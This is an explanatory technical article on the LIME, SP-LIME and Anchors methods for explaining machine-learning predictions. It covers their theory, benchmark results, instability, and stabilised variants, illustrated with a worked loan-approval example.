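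### Choosing which predictions to explain

People learn little about the model as a whole from one explanation, and few will read hundreds. SP-LIME, also from the 2016 paper, picks a small set of instances to show them. SP stands for "submodular pick" because the problem is submodular, meaning that a further explanation adds less the more explanations a person has already seen.

SP-LIME first runs LIME on every instance in a collection. It then scores each feature by adding up the absolute weights the feature received across all the explanations and taking the square root. Finally, it tries to choose B instances, where B is the number of explanations a person is willing to read, so that the features appearing in at least one chosen explanation have the highest possible total score. If the chosen explanations already include "excellent" and "dull", another explanation raises the total only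 if it adds a new word, such as "plot".

Finding the best set is computationally hard, so SP-LIME builds one greedily. At each step it adds the instance that most increases the total, until it has B instances. For problems of this kind, greedy selection is guaranteed to reach at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible total. The guarantee doesn't cover the quality of LIME's explanations, so if LIME gives large weights to irrelevant features, SP-LIME will choose instances that display them. Ribeiro and colleagues also left open how to score features for images, since a patch in one photograph has no counterpart in another.

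### The simulated tests of 2016

In the LIME paper, Ribeiro and colleagues tested the method on two collections of 2,000 product reviews each, one of books and one of DVDs. In the first experiment, they trained models they could inspect directly (sparse logistic regressions and decision trees) and limited them to using at most ten words for any prediction. LIME's ten-word explanations included, on average, over 90% of the words the model had used, for both kinds of model and both collections.

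A rival method that removed words one at a time did much worse on the trees, because removing a single word often didn't change a tree's answer. LIME's high recall is a success, but recall measures only whether a word made the list, not whether its weight had the right size or even the right sign. The models were also among the simplest text classifiers.

The second experiment simulated a user deciding which predictions to trust. Ribeiro and colleagues marked a random quarter of the features as untrustworthy and labeled a prediction untrustworthy if removing those features changed it. Without seeing these labels, the simulated user subtracted the marked features' weights in the LIME explanation and distrusted the prediction if the surrogate's answer changed. LIME outperformed three alternatives for all four types of black box. Two of the alternatives provided no weights, so their simulated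 users distrusted any prediction whose explanation contained a marked feature. This cruder rule may account for some of LIME's lead over them.

In the last simulation, a simulated user had to choose the better of two random forests. Ribeiro and colleagues added ten artificial features that were related to the class in the training and validation data but not in the test data. They kept pairs of forests whose validation accuracy was within 0.1% and whose test accuracy differed by at least 5%, so the user could not rely on validation accuracy to choose. The user read B explanations, marked every artificial feature that appeared, and chose the forest with fewer predictions that depended on marked features. Over 800 runs, the user found the better forest most often with LIME explanations of instances chosen by SP-LIME. The advantage over randomly chosen instances was largest when the user saw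 only a few explanations.

All of this assumes that the user recognises every bad feature on sight and never misreads a weight. The paper also reports studies with people, including one on newsgroup classifiers and one on photographs of huskies and wolves.

### How LIME compares in recent benchmarks

Newer tests check more than whether an explanation includes the right features. In *AGOP-IxG*, Katakam (2026) generated datasets from known formulas with 20 features, of which only five or six mattered, and trained a neural network on each dataset. Katakam then compared explanations of the network's correct predictions with the formula, measuring how well each method ranked the features (1 is a perfect match) and how much of the total weight it gave to irrelevant features.

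| Formula behind the data | Ranking, LIME | Ranking, SHAP | Weight on irrelevant features, LIME | Weight on irrelevant features, SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.696 | 0.642 | 17% | 16% |
| Non-linear, few features | 0.358 | 0.511 | 62% | 41% |
| Products of features | 0.230 | 0.466 | 63% | 50% |

LIME performs well when the formula is a weighted sum and poorly when features multiply each other, as the "not bad" example would suggest. In the last row, 14 of the 20 features are irrelevant, and LIME puts 63% of the weight on them, which is not much better than the 70% they would get if the weight were spread evenly. The comparison is somewhat unfair to LIME because Katakam used 1,000 copies rather than 5,000, and the version of SHAP in the test uses the network's internals, unlike Kernel SHAP. Also, for the two non-linear formulas, the correct answer was the formula's slope at the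 instance multiplied by the feature's value, which isn't quite what LIME estimates.

On real data there is no known formula, so researchers typically remove or alter the features an explanation ranks highest and see how the model responds. The differences between methods are smaller in these tests and don't all favour SHAP. When Katakam removed the top features from income and credit data and retrained the network, the five methods compared scored within 0.01 of one another. That test averages many explanations into a single ranking, which may hide errors in individual ones. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) scored LIME and SHAP on groups of models that predict about equally well. LIME had the higher rank correlation for faithfulness on house prices (0.711 against 0.626) and a slightly higher one on wine quality (0.313 against 0.290). For models that make decisions about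 text, *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) found that LIME and Kernel SHAP both beat removing one feature at a time. LIME was slightly ahead on one of three measures, and the other two showed no significant difference.

Faithfulness scores are hard to interpret without a baseline. In *Improved Predictive Performance and Interpretability for Mesomorphic Neural Networks* (2026), LIME scored 0.79 for faithfulness on linear data, 0.66 on non-linear data and 0.79 on data with abrupt steps. SHAP scored 0.79, 0.62 and 0.86. Random explanations scored 0.58, 0.56 and 0.65, which makes both methods' results less impressive than they first appear.

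The widest comparison, covering 32 tabular datasets and three types of model, gave the least favourable result for LIME. In *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data*, Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues (2026) grouped the models by predictive performance and scored the explanations' faithfulness from −1 to 1. On cases that all the models got right, LIME's group averages ranged from −0.08 to 0.28 and Kernel SHAP's from 0.28 to 0.57. LIME's explanations changed far less than Kernel SHAP's when the input was slightly altered, but stability is of limited value if an explanation doesn't match the model.

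The measure probably favoured Kernel SHAP. It replaces features and records the change in output. The simplest method in the study does exactly this, and it often scored above 0.98. Kernel SHAP also replaces features with baseline values, while LIME was run with random noise added to them. On a second measure, which removes features in order of importance, the methods scored almost the same.

Pereira and colleagues also ran LIME with 200 copies and a bandwidth of 0.1, far from the package's defaults of 5,000 copies and 3.75 for a table of 25 columns. At a bandwidth of 0.1, a copy only 0.3 away from the instance has a closeness weight of about 0.0001, so a handful of copies can determine the fit. They suspect the bandwidth was a problem, because too narrow a neighbourhood may hold too little information about the model, while too wide a one is no longer local.

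## What LIME's weights measure and why they vary

LIME draws its altered copies at random, so two explanations of the same prediction can differ. Garreau and von Luxburg worked out the values that LIME's weights for tabular data approach as the number of copies grows. Their result shows what LIME measures and helps distinguish the variation that more queries remove from the variation that comes from LIME's settings and remains.

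### The values the weights approach

LIME's final regression depends on the copies only through a few averages, such as the average output of all copies and the average output of those that stay in the instance's bin. These averages converge as the number of copies grows, and so do the weights. Garreau and von Luxburg prove that, with enough copies, the weights are very likely to be within any chosen tolerance of fixed values, for which they give a formula. The theorem requires the model's output to be bounded and the instance to lie within the range of the bins. It also assumes that LIME uses every feature and that the final regression has no penalty, though the penalty makes almost no difference at the default settings.

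The formula is simplest when the bandwidth is so large that all copies count equally:

weight of feature j = p/(p − 1) × (mean output when feature j stays in the instance's bin − overall mean output),

where p is the number of bins per feature. The factor p/(p − 1) turns a comparison with all copies into a comparison with the copies outside the bin. A weight is therefore the average output of copies inside the instance's bin minus the average output of copies outside it.

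The theorem also gives a sufficient number of copies, but far fewer are enough in practice. For the two-column loan table, the sufficient number is about 4 × 10¹⁵ copies to guarantee an error below 0.1 with 95% probability. LIME's default of 5,000 copies normally gives an error well below 0.1.

### Two applicants, one explanation

The loan model approves 31.25% of all copies. Among copies with an income between 40 and 60, half earn at least 50 and half of those owe little enough, so the model approves 25%. Among copies with a debt between 10 and 20, the debt is always acceptable and only income matters, so it approves 62.5%. With four bins, applicant A's weights for approval are:

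income: 4/3 × (0.25 − 0.3125) = −0.083

debt: 4/3 × (0.625 − 0.3125) = +0.417

These weights explain A's refusal poorly. Income is the only obstacle to approval, yet its weight is small because A's bin contains incomes on both sides of the threshold. The surrogate's constant, 0.229, and its weights add up to a score of 0.5625 for A, which is closer to approval than to refusal.

Applicant B, whom the model approves, gets exactly the same weights and the same score. A and B fall in the same bin for both features, or the same box, and LIME uses nothing else about them. Smaller bins separate the two:

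| Setting | A: income | A: debt | B: income | B: debt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four bins, all copies count equally | −0.083 | +0.417 | −0.083 | +0.417 |
| Four bins, copies outside one range count 0.72 and outside both 0.51 | −0.091 | +0.409 | −0.091 | +0.409 |
| Four bins, copies outside one range count 0.41 and outside both 0.17 | −0.105 | +0.395 | −0.105 | +0.395 |
| Eight bins, all copies count equally | −0.357 | +0.357 | +0.214 | +0.357 |

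The second row uses the default bandwidth as Garreau and von Luxburg write it, and the third uses the closeness weights from the LIME paper's kernel. The number of bins matters much more here than the choice between these two, which makes little difference. With eight bins, the income threshold of 50 falls on the edge between two bins, so A's income counts clearly against approval and B's counts for it.

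Choosing the number of bins by R² would favor four over eight, although eight gives better explanations. When all copies count equally, R² is 0.16 for both applicants with four bins, but falls to 0.13 for A and 0.09 for B with eight. A narrower bin applies to fewer copies, so whether a copy is inside it accounts for less of the variation in the model's output.

### What LIME gets right

The formula implies that a feature the model does not use gets a weight of zero, because the mean output is the same inside and outside the instance's bin. Garreau and von Luxburg prove this for every bandwidth. They also checked it on a wine-quality model that did not use six of its inputs, and those six got weights of zero apart from sampling noise.

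The proof relies on LIME drawing each column independently, which is also what produces impossible applicants. Suppose the lender's table includes monthly income but the model uses only yearly income. With independent draws, monthly income gets no weight. If LIME drew realistic copies instead, the two incomes would always be in matching bins. The regression couldn't separate their effects, and its penalty would split the weight equally between them, even though the model doesn't use monthly income.

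For a linear model, each LIME weight is proportional to the model's coefficient. If a model is the sum of two others, its LIME weights are the sums of theirs, so the explanation of a random forest is the average of the explanations of its trees. Small changes in a model's scores can't change the weights much. Garreau and von Luxburg's bound implies that if two loan models' scores never differ by more than 0.01, their LIME weights differ by at most about 0.06 at the default bandwidth.

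### How bins can erase or reverse a weight

Proportional weights can still be misleading. Suppose another lender's model returns a score of 0.01 × income. The theory gives income a weight of 0.01 × (the mean income in the applicant's bin − the average of the other bins' means).

For B, who earns 56, the four-bin weight is 0.01 × (50 − 63.3) = −0.133. With five bins, B's bin runs from 52 to 68 and has a mean of 60. The other four means also average 60, so the weight is zero even though the score depends only on income. Garreau and von Luxburg produced the same effect with a linear model of ten features, where changing from four bins to five brought all ten weights close to zero.

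The weight changes suddenly when an applicant's income crosses the edge of a bin. With four bins, it is −0.133 for an income of 59 and +0.133 for an income of 61, even though the model treats an extra thousand of income the same way everywhere. The sign shows only whether the applicant's bin has a higher or lower mean score than the other bins. A negative weight therefore doesn't mean that earning more would lower the score.

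### How bandwidth can reverse a weight

The bandwidth can't cause this in a linear model under LIME's default settings. A copy loses the same amount of closeness weight whether its income is just outside the applicant's bin or far outside it, so changing the bandwidth doesn't change the average income of the copies outside the bin.

When features interact, the sign of a feature's weight can depend on how much LIME favors copies close to the original. Suppose an artificial model approves an applicant if income and debt are both in A's ranges or both outside them. When all copies count equally, only a quarter have a debt in A's range. The model therefore approves 25% of the copies that keep A's income range and 75% of those that don't, which gives income a weight of −0.5. If each feature outside its range instead cuts a copy's closeness weight to a fifth, copies with A's debt range make up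 62.5% of the total closeness weight, and income's weight becomes 0.625 − 0.375 = +0.25. The signs differ because the two explanations average over different populations of applicants, not because of a fitting error.

Garreau and von Luxburg saw such a reversal on the wine data, where the weight of one feature changed sign as they varied the bandwidth. In an earlier paper, *Explaining the Explainer* (2020), they studied a variant of LIME that measures closeness by the actual values instead of the bins. In this variant, the choice of bandwidth can remove a feature from the explanation even when the model is linear. Their example was the model 10x₁ − 10x₂, which ignored eight other features. At a bandwidth of 1 the weights were about 11.4 and −4.1, although the two features matter equally to the model, and at 0.53 the second weight disappeared.

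For tabular data, Garreau and von Luxburg recommend a large bandwidth and consider the default satisfactory. In *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, Mardaoui and Garreau (2021) are less satisfied with the default for text, but know of no principled way to choose a better one. A large bandwidth avoids the range of bandwidths that gives erratic results, but it makes LIME much less local. If all copies count equally, the explanation depends on the instance only through the bins it falls in.

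LIME has a related problem with tables that have many columns. Visani, Bagli and colleagues (2020), in *Statistical stability indices for LIME*, applied LIME to a credit-scoring model with 100 variables, and many features got small, nearly equal weights. They attribute this to the distances between the instance and its copies. With 100 columns of four bins each, a copy matches the instance in 25 columns on average, and about 95% of copies lie between 8.1 and 9.2 units away. Since hardly any copy is much closer than the rest, the closeness weights can't pick out a neighbourhood. Visani and colleagues leave it to the user to reduce the number of variables before training the model.

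### Influence from distant regions

Decision trees, like the loan rule, divide the inputs into rectangles and give the same output throughout each one. An applicant with an income of 25 and a debt of 12 could not win approval through any change in debt alone, so debt has no local influence. LIME still gives debt a weight of +0.417, the same as for A, because low debt helps the copies with high incomes win approval.

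Garreau and von Luxburg call such effects artefacts. In their experiment, a tree learned a function that was flat except for one bump. LIME still gave the first feature a large weight at points far from the bump if those points were in line with it in that direction. They suggest that measuring distance by the actual values may reduce the problem, and that such alignments are rarer with many features.

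The artefact also appears in tests of whether LIME finds local features. Zhang, Song and colleagues (2019), in *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?*, generated data with eight features, using a decision tree to divide the inputs into six regions. Three features mattered inside each region, and three determined which region a point belonged to. They trained a random forest on the data and ran LIME 100 times on one point from each region. LIME mostly picked the features that separated the regions and often missed the ones that mattered locally. When they drew the perturbed copies of one point from a spread one-tenth as wide, LIME found the three local features.

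A wider spread is acceptable if the reader wants to know about the model's overall structure, so Zhang and colleagues advise users to choose the spread deliberately. But a list of weights doesn't show whether the spread was wide or narrow. *Regional Explanations* (2026) still reports that LIME struggles to find the locally important variables of a piecewise-defined model.

### Words and image patches

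For text, Mardaoui and Garreau prove that the weights also approach fixed values. If a model checks only whether one word is present, that word gets a weight of 1 and all the others get 0. Mardaoui and Garreau also tried a model that returns 1 for a restaurant review if it contains "food", or if it contains both "about" and "everything". LIME gave these three words large weights and all other words weights near 0.

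Many text classifiers are linear in TF-IDF, a score that is high for words frequent in the document but rare in the whole collection. For these classifiers, a word's LIME weight is about 1.36 × its coefficient × its TF-IDF score. With text too, the choice of bandwidth can change the sign of a weight. In one example, the word "came" had a negative weight at a bandwidth of about 0.1 but a positive weight at bandwidths above 0.2, including the default of 0.25.

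Garreau and Mardaoui (2021), in *What Does LIME Really See in Images?*, derive the corresponding result for images. With a large bandwidth, the weight of a patch is 2 × (mean output when the patch is visible − overall mean output). This is the formula for tables with p = 2, since LIME hides each patch with probability 1/2. An important patch can therefore get a weight near zero if the replacement colour is close to the original, because hiding the patch then barely changes the image.

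They tested the theory on a detector that returns 1 if every pixel of a certain shape is bright. If the whole shape is inside one patch, that patch gets a weight of 1. If it spans k patches, each gets about 1/2^(k−1), or 0.5 for two patches and 0.25 for three. A patch that contains only a sliver of the shape gets the same weight as the others. For a shape spread over ten patches, the weights are about 0.002, and only one copy in 1,024 keeps all ten visible. LIME makes 1,000 copies by default, so it could easily miss such a shape.

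Garreau and Mardaoui also found a link between LIME and integrated gradients, a method that needs access to the model's gradients. Integrated gradients averages the gradient along a straight path from the replacement image to the original, then multiplies the average by the change in each pixel. For a smooth model, summing these values within each patch roughly reproduces LIME's ranking of the patches. They measured the overlap between the two methods' top five patches on a scale from 0 (none shared) to 1 (all shared). The overlap was 0.99 for a network with one hidden layer and 0.35 for the much larger Inception-V3, compared with 0.05 expected by chance. The link does not hold for random forests, because their gradient is zero almost everywhere.

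### Variation between runs

All these values assume an unlimited number of copies, and actual runs deviate from them by chance. For applicant A, with four bins and all copies counting equally, the income weight has a standard deviation of about 0.014 between runs of 5,000 copies. With 100 copies, the standard deviation is about 0.096, which is larger than the weight, and roughly one run in five would give income a positive weight. Quadrupling the number of copies halves the standard deviation. Adding copies would not separate A's explanation from B's, because both converge to the same weights.

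The noise matters more when LIME also selects features, because a tiny difference can change which ones it lists. In *S-LIME*, Zhou, Hooker and Wang (2021) explained one prediction of a random forest for breast cancer 100 times, using 1,000 copies and asking for five features each time. Only three features appeared consistently, and even these changed order. They note that Lasso, which selected the features, is prone to admitting irrelevant ones early on.

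Visani and colleagues propose two indices for measuring this variation. The Variables Stability Index is the share of selected features that two runs have in common, averaged over every pair of runs. If one run selects income, debt and age and another selects income, debt and postcode, that pair scores 67%. The Coefficients Stability Index checks whether a feature's weights in different runs are statistically equal. A user needs both indices because LIME may select the same features every time and still give them very different weights.

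Fixing the random seed makes LIME return the same weights every time, but it doesn't reduce the sampling noise, because those weights still come from just one of many possible random samples.

Some explanations are stable without any correction. Zhang and colleagues trained a random forest to imitate COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores how likely a defendant is to reoffend. LIME consistently selected the same five features, including race and age, over 50 runs and for two different defendants, so Zhang and colleagues considered the explanations trustworthy. But consistent explanations can also be poor, as they would be for A and B. Repeated runs can show that an explanation is too noisy to use, but their agreement doesn't establish that it is faithful.

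For images, using a generator to fill the removed regions can make LIME's explanations less consistent between runs. Lindl and colleagues explained each of 100 images ten times, and consistency was 0.889 with ordinary LIME but 0.723 when the older inpainting network filled the gaps.

### Variation between near-identical inputs

A person might also expect two almost identical inputs to get similar explanations. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, turned this expectation into a test. For an input x with explanation g(x), they search nearby inputs x′ for the largest value of

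‖g(x) − g(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖,

which is the change in the explanation divided by the change in the input. There is no ideal value for this ratio, so they use it only to compare methods.

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola found that LIME and SHAP were both stable on a linear classifier, but on a small neural network their explanations varied considerably between neighbouring points. When they added slight noise to a picture of a handwritten digit, the network's output barely changed, but some of the explanations changed dramatically. LIME was the most sensitive of the methods they tried on digits, which they attribute to its use of whole patches. A small change in the pixels can move the borders of a patch.

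For tables, Garreau and von Luxburg suggest that the bins may be responsible. In the linear-score example, the weight jumps by 0.267 at an income of 60. Two incomes on either side of that edge give a ratio of 1.3 if they are 0.2 apart and 13 if they are 0.02 apart, so the result depends on how close the search gets to the edge. If each explanation also uses a fresh random draw, sampling noise enters the ratio too, and a search for the worst case will tend to find it. More queries would remove this noise but not the jump.

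*Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) proves that the explanations from a version of LIME without bins change smoothly as the input changes. The limit on how fast they change doesn't depend on the number of features, but it becomes weaker as the model gets steeper or the neighbourhood smaller. The limit guarantees nothing for the loan model, because that model's output jumps at the boundary.

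Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola think that whether an explanation should be steady where the model isn't depends on the explanation's purpose. Someone debugging a model may want to see every influence on the output, including erratic ones. Someone who hopes to learn about the underlying phenomenon needs the influences that persist across similar inputs.

An explanation method can also be more accurate than others but less robust. *Evaluating Local Explanations using White-box Models* (2021) compared LIME, SHAP and LPI on logistic regression and naive Bayes models, which are simple enough that the correct explanations are known. LIME was the most accurate of the three and the least robust.

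### Stabilised versions of LIME

The most direct repair is to draw more copies until the answer stops changing. S-LIME, the method of Zhou and colleagues, decides how many are needed while it selects features. The next feature to enter Lasso's selection is the one most correlated with whatever the surrogate hasn't yet accounted for. At each step, S-LIME does the following:

1. Take the two leading candidates and compute the difference between their correlations.
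2. Test whether the same candidate would probably lead again with a fresh set of copies.
3. If so, accept it and go on to the next step.
4. If not, estimate how many copies would settle the question, draw that many and start again.

The number of copies required grows with the square of the ratio between the required score and the current one. Suppose the test requires a score of 1.645 and 1,000 copies give a score of 0.5. S-LIME then needs 1,000 × (1.645/0.5)², or about 10,800 copies. If two features are equally important, no number of copies will be enough, so the user sets a maximum.

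S-LIME needs more queries than LIME but doesn't reduce fidelity, because it estimates the same quantity. For the same reason, it can't correct a poor choice of bins or bandwidth.

DLIME, introduced by Zafar and Khan in 2019, avoids random draws. It groups the training data into clusters, finds the cluster nearest to the instance and fits the surrogate to the real rows in it. The result is the same on every run, but Visani and colleagues warn that the fit may be bad in regions with few training points. Also, if a yes-or-no model refuses every applicant in A's cluster, its outputs are all the same and every weight is zero. Like Anchors on tables, DLIME needs training data.

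BayLIME uses prior information, which the user supplies as an initial guess for each weight and a degree of confidence in that guess. The final weight is a compromise between the guess and the weight estimated from the copies. In the loan example with 100 copies, suppose the guess for income is zero and is given as much confidence as the data. The variation between runs falls by half, from 0.096 to 0.048, but the average weight also falls by half, from −0.083 to −0.042. A good guess would make the explanation more accurate as well as steadier, but a bad one makes it consistently wrong.

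*OptiLIME* (2020) makes the trade-off between stability and fidelity explicit. A wide neighbourhood steadies the weights because many copies contribute, but a straight line usually fits a wide region less well. OptiLIME searches for the bandwidth that gives the most stable weights while keeping R² at a level the user considers adequate. This is more principled than accepting a default bandwidth, but R² measures the fit to the copies, and in the loan example it was higher for the worse explanation.

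Under a narrow bandwidth, LIME wastes most of its queries on copies that barely affect the explanation. In a table with 20 columns and four bins per column, the average copy differs from the instance in 15 columns. At a bandwidth of 1, the LIME paper's kernel gives such a copy a closeness weight of about 0.0000003. *GLIME* (2023) gives a number of copies that is sufficient for LIME to be accurate, and it grows exponentially with the number of features. It includes a factor of 2^(4d) for d features, which is about 10²⁴ when d is 20. The GLIME method draws close copies more often, so it doesn't need to discount distant ones afterwards. If LIME's weighting is built into the sampling, GLIME reaches the same explanation with fewer queries. Choosing a different local distribution changes what the explanation measures.

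More recent variants also replace the surrogate or the neighbourhood. HF-LIME, from *Beyond Linear Surrogates*, draws its copies from a ball around the instance and fits a function made of straight pieces whose slope can change where they join. It had smaller errors than another variant, LEMON, and its greater stability didn't reduce its fidelity.

*Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) uses a tree-like neural network as the surrogate, which can represent thresholds and interactions that a weighted sum can't. The paper scores stability over repeated draws for one input separately from regularity, the consistency of explanations across similar inputs. Separate scores are useful because drawing more copies improves stability but can't remove a jump at the edge of a bin.

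*ABLE* (2025) builds its local surrogate from adversarial pairs, which are similar inputs that the black-box model puts in different classes. Each pair brackets a nearby piece of the decision boundary. For applicant A, the pairs would have incomes just below and just above 50, so the surrogate would show income as the obstacle. Finding these pairs requires a search, and the result describes the boundary near A instead of the black-box model's average behaviour around A.

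## How Anchors searches for a sufficient rule

LIME gives "not" a positive weight in the review "This movie is not bad". A reader may then expect "not" to have the same effect in a review that says "not good", where it does the opposite. Ribeiro and colleagues designed Anchors to avoid this mistake. For the first review, it returns the rule that if "not" and "bad" are both present, the prediction is positive. A reader can see that this rule doesn't cover the second review.

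### Precision and coverage

A rule R is a set of conditions that are all true of the instance x. In a text, a condition is that a certain word is present. In a table, it is usually that a value stays in the instance's range. The precision of a rule is the share of altered copies satisfying it that keep the original prediction, and its coverage is the share of all altered copies that satisfy it:

prec(R) = E[1(f(z) = f(x))], with z drawn from D(z | R)

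cov(R) = E[R(z)], with z drawn from D(z)

D is the perturbation distribution, and D(z | R) is the same distribution limited to copies that satisfy the rule R. The term 1(f(z) = f(x)) is 1 if the model makes the same prediction for the copy z as for the instance x, and 0 otherwise. R(z) is 1 if the copy satisfies the rule and 0 otherwise.

An anchor is a rule whose precision is at least τ. Anchors can only estimate precision from a sample of copies, so it asks for a high probability of reaching τ and looks for the rule that

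maximises cov(R), subject to P(prec(R) ≥ τ) ≥ 1 − δ.

The two numbers allow for different errors. With τ at 0.95, the prediction may change on up to 5% of the copies that satisfy the rule. With δ at 0.05, there is also a 5% risk that the sample was misleading and the true precision is below 0.95. Estimating coverage takes no queries to the black box, because checking whether a copy satisfies a rule doesn't require a prediction.

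*Nothing Else Matters* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) describes an earlier version of the method, called aLIME, which looked for the shortest rule with sufficient precision. Short rules are easy to read and usually have high coverage, but even a rule with a single condition can apply to very few people. The 2018 version therefore maximises coverage directly.

### Adding one condition at a time

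The number of possible rules doubles with every condition that could be included. A person described by 12 features has 4,096 possible rules, and a review of 100 different words has about 10³⁰. The simplest version of the search builds a single rule greedily:

1. Start with the empty rule, which has no conditions and applies to every copy.
2. Make a list of candidates, each of which adds one unused condition to the current rule.
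3. Query the black box on copies that satisfy each candidate, and keep the candidate with the highest estimated precision.
4. Stop if that candidate passes the precision test. Otherwise, go back to step 2.

Step 3 uses almost all the queries. Giving every candidate the same number of queries would waste most of them on rules that are clearly poor after a few copies.

### Choosing the best candidate with few queries

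Ribeiro and colleagues treat step 3 as a multi-armed bandit problem, named after a gambler who faces several slot machines ("arms") with unknown payout rates. Each candidate rule is an arm, and pulling it means drawing one copy that satisfies the rule and querying the black box. The reward is 1 if the prediction is unchanged and 0 if it isn't, so an arm's average reward is the rule's precision. The goal is to identify the best arm quickly, not to maximize the total reward.

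Anchors uses KL-LUCB, an algorithm from *Information Complexity in Bandit Subset Selection* (Kaufmann and Kalyanakrishnan, 2013). KL-LUCB keeps a lower and an upper bound on each candidate's precision. At every step it selects the leader, which has the highest observed precision, and the rival with the highest upper bound. It draws one more copy for each and updates their bounds. It stops when the rival's upper bound is at most ε above the leader's lower bound. With probability at least 1 − δ, the chosen rule's precision is then within ε of the best candidate's. The paper compares this targeted sampling with "racing", which samples all the surviving candidates equally and drops the losers, and finds strong evidence in favour of the targeted approach.

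The bounds come from the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how badly one probability distribution accounts for another. Suppose a share p of n copies kept the prediction. The bounds are the lowest and highest values of q for which

n × [p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))] ≤ β.

The bounds enclose every true precision q that would not make the observed share too surprising, and β sets the cutoff. For a single check, β can be ln(1/δ), which is about 3 when δ is 0.05. KL-LUCB uses a larger value because it checks many candidates many times.

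These bounds need especially few copies when a rule rarely fails. If all n copies keep the prediction, the lower bound is e^(−β/n), so with β at 3, 59 copies are enough to show that precision is at least 0.95. The 2016 version would need about 600 because it used Hoeffding's inequality, which gives a margin of √(β/2n) whatever share of the copies is observed to keep the prediction. For rules that keep the prediction half the time, the two bounds are nearly the same. *A KL-LUCB Bandit Algorithm* (2017) makes a similar point about crowdsourcing, where leading algorithms relied on bounds that did not account for the fixed limits on the rewards.

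For applicant A, with eight income ranges and eight debt ranges, the first two candidates are "income 40–50" and "debt 10–15". Suppose that ten copies of each give ten refusals for income and four for debt. With β at 3, the lower bound for income is 0.74 and the upper bound for debt is 0.76. The difference of 0.02 is within an ε of 0.1, so Anchors selects income after 20 queries. Establishing that its precision is at least 0.95 takes another 49 queries.

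That last check can take very long for a rule whose true precision is almost exactly 0.95, because the search keeps drawing copies until both bounds are above τ or both are below it. Two candidates of nearly equal precision can also be hard to separate. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest raising ε or δ in such cases, or setting a maximum number of copies.

### Keeping several rules

A greedy search can't undo a bad choice. The artificial model approves applicants whose income and debt are both in A's ranges or both outside them. If we add a third column, age, that the model ignores, and each column has four ranges, the empty rule has a precision of 0.625. Fixing income or debt alone lowers the precision to 0.25, while fixing age leaves it unchanged. Greedy search therefore adds age first and ends with all three conditions, for a coverage of 1/64. Income and debt together would have been enough,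 with a coverage of 1/16.

The full method uses a beam search, which keeps the best B rules at each length instead of only one. It extends each of these rules by one condition, and KL-LUCB selects the best B of the results. In the artificial example, the beam keeps the income, debt and age rules after the first round and finds the pair in the second.

Whenever a rule passes the precision test and has higher coverage than the best anchor so far, it becomes the new best anchor. An extra condition can never raise coverage, so the search also discards any candidate whose coverage is no greater than the best anchor's. The search ends when no candidates are left.

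Ribeiro and colleagues set τ to 0.95, B to 10, ε to 0.1 and δ to 0.05. They call these values reasonable and leave testing their effect to later work. Each explanation took from a few seconds to a few minutes. *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (2022) later varied the threshold τ for gradient boosted trees (models that add up many small decision trees) on six datasets. A higher threshold produced a larger number of distinct rules, so fewer people shared an explanation.

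### Applicant A's refusal

For A, the search has only four rules to consider:

| Conditions | Coverage, four ranges | Precision, four ranges | Coverage, eight ranges | Precision, eight ranges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.69 | 1 | 0.69 |
| Income | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 1 |
| Debt | 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.125 | 0.375 |
| Income and debt | 0.0625 | 0.50 | 0.016 | 1 |

With four ranges, no rule comes near 0.95 precision, because A's income range includes incomes on both sides of the lender's threshold. Adding A's debt to the rule lowers its precision, because A's debt is acceptable and fixing it removes all the copies that the model refuses for too much debt. Adding a condition never increases a rule's coverage, and it doesn't always increase precision.

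With eight ranges, "income 40–50" is an anchor with a precision of 1. It identifies the reason for the refusal, which LIME's weights with four bins did not. The model refuses everyone who earns less than 50, which is 37.5% of applicants, but the anchor covers only 12.5% because its condition is limited to A's own range. If the search could merge neighbouring ranges into "income below 50", the coverage would triple with no loss of precision.

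Applicant B's approval needs two conditions, because neither high income nor low debt is ever enough alone. With eight ranges, the anchor is "income 50–60 and debt 10–15", which has a precision of 1 and a coverage of 0.016. It applies to one in twenty of the applicants the model approves.

When every condition fixes a word or a category, the search can always fall back on a rule that includes all of the instance's conditions, because a copy that keeps all of them is the instance itself. Ribeiro and colleagues write that a rule matching the instance exactly is always a valid anchor, but this isn't true when the conditions are ranges. The rule with all four of A's ranges has a precision of only 0.50.

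Alibi also cuts each feature into four ranges at the quartiles by default, according to the *anchor tabular* reference page from Seldon, the company that develops the library. If the ranges make the precision threshold unreachable, the documentation explains, Alibi returns the rule with the highest coverage among those that missed it. The output includes the rule's precision, so a user who checks the precision will notice the failure, but one who reads only the rule will mistake it for an anchor.

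In *Improving Anchor-based Explanations*, Delaunay, Galárraga and Largouët (2020) looked for better ways to cut numerical features into ranges. The position of the cuts matters more than their number. Two income ranges divided at 50 would give A an anchor with a coverage of 0.375, three times the coverage with eight equal ranges. Quartiles depend only on how the applicants are distributed, so they match the model's thresholds only by chance.

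### Empty, long and conflicting rules

Sometimes the best anchor is the empty rule, which has no conditions. If the lender's model refused 97% of applicants, the empty rule would pass at a threshold of 0.95, and the whole explanation would be "refused whatever the details". Alibi's documentation notes that this is typical of very imbalanced data. The explanation is correct, but it doesn't help an applicant who wants to know why they were refused.

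An instance near the decision boundary tends to need a long anchor. In Ribeiro and colleagues' census example, a model predicted with a probability of only 0.57 that a man earned over $50,000. The anchor needed nine of his 12 features, because almost any change to them changed the prediction. He was a white, married American man aged 29 to 37, a husband and high-school graduate in a blue-collar job, with low capital losses.

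A reader learns little from such a rule except that the prediction was a close call, since hardly anyone else fits it. Ribeiro and colleagues think a LIME explanation may be preferable here because its weights show which way each feature pushed the prediction, though readers may still apply them to the wrong people. Closeness to the boundary does not by itself make a rule long. An applicant with an income of 49.9 is almost at the boundary, and "income 40–50" is a perfect anchor for that applicant too. The nine-condition rule is long partly because the census model uses many features together.

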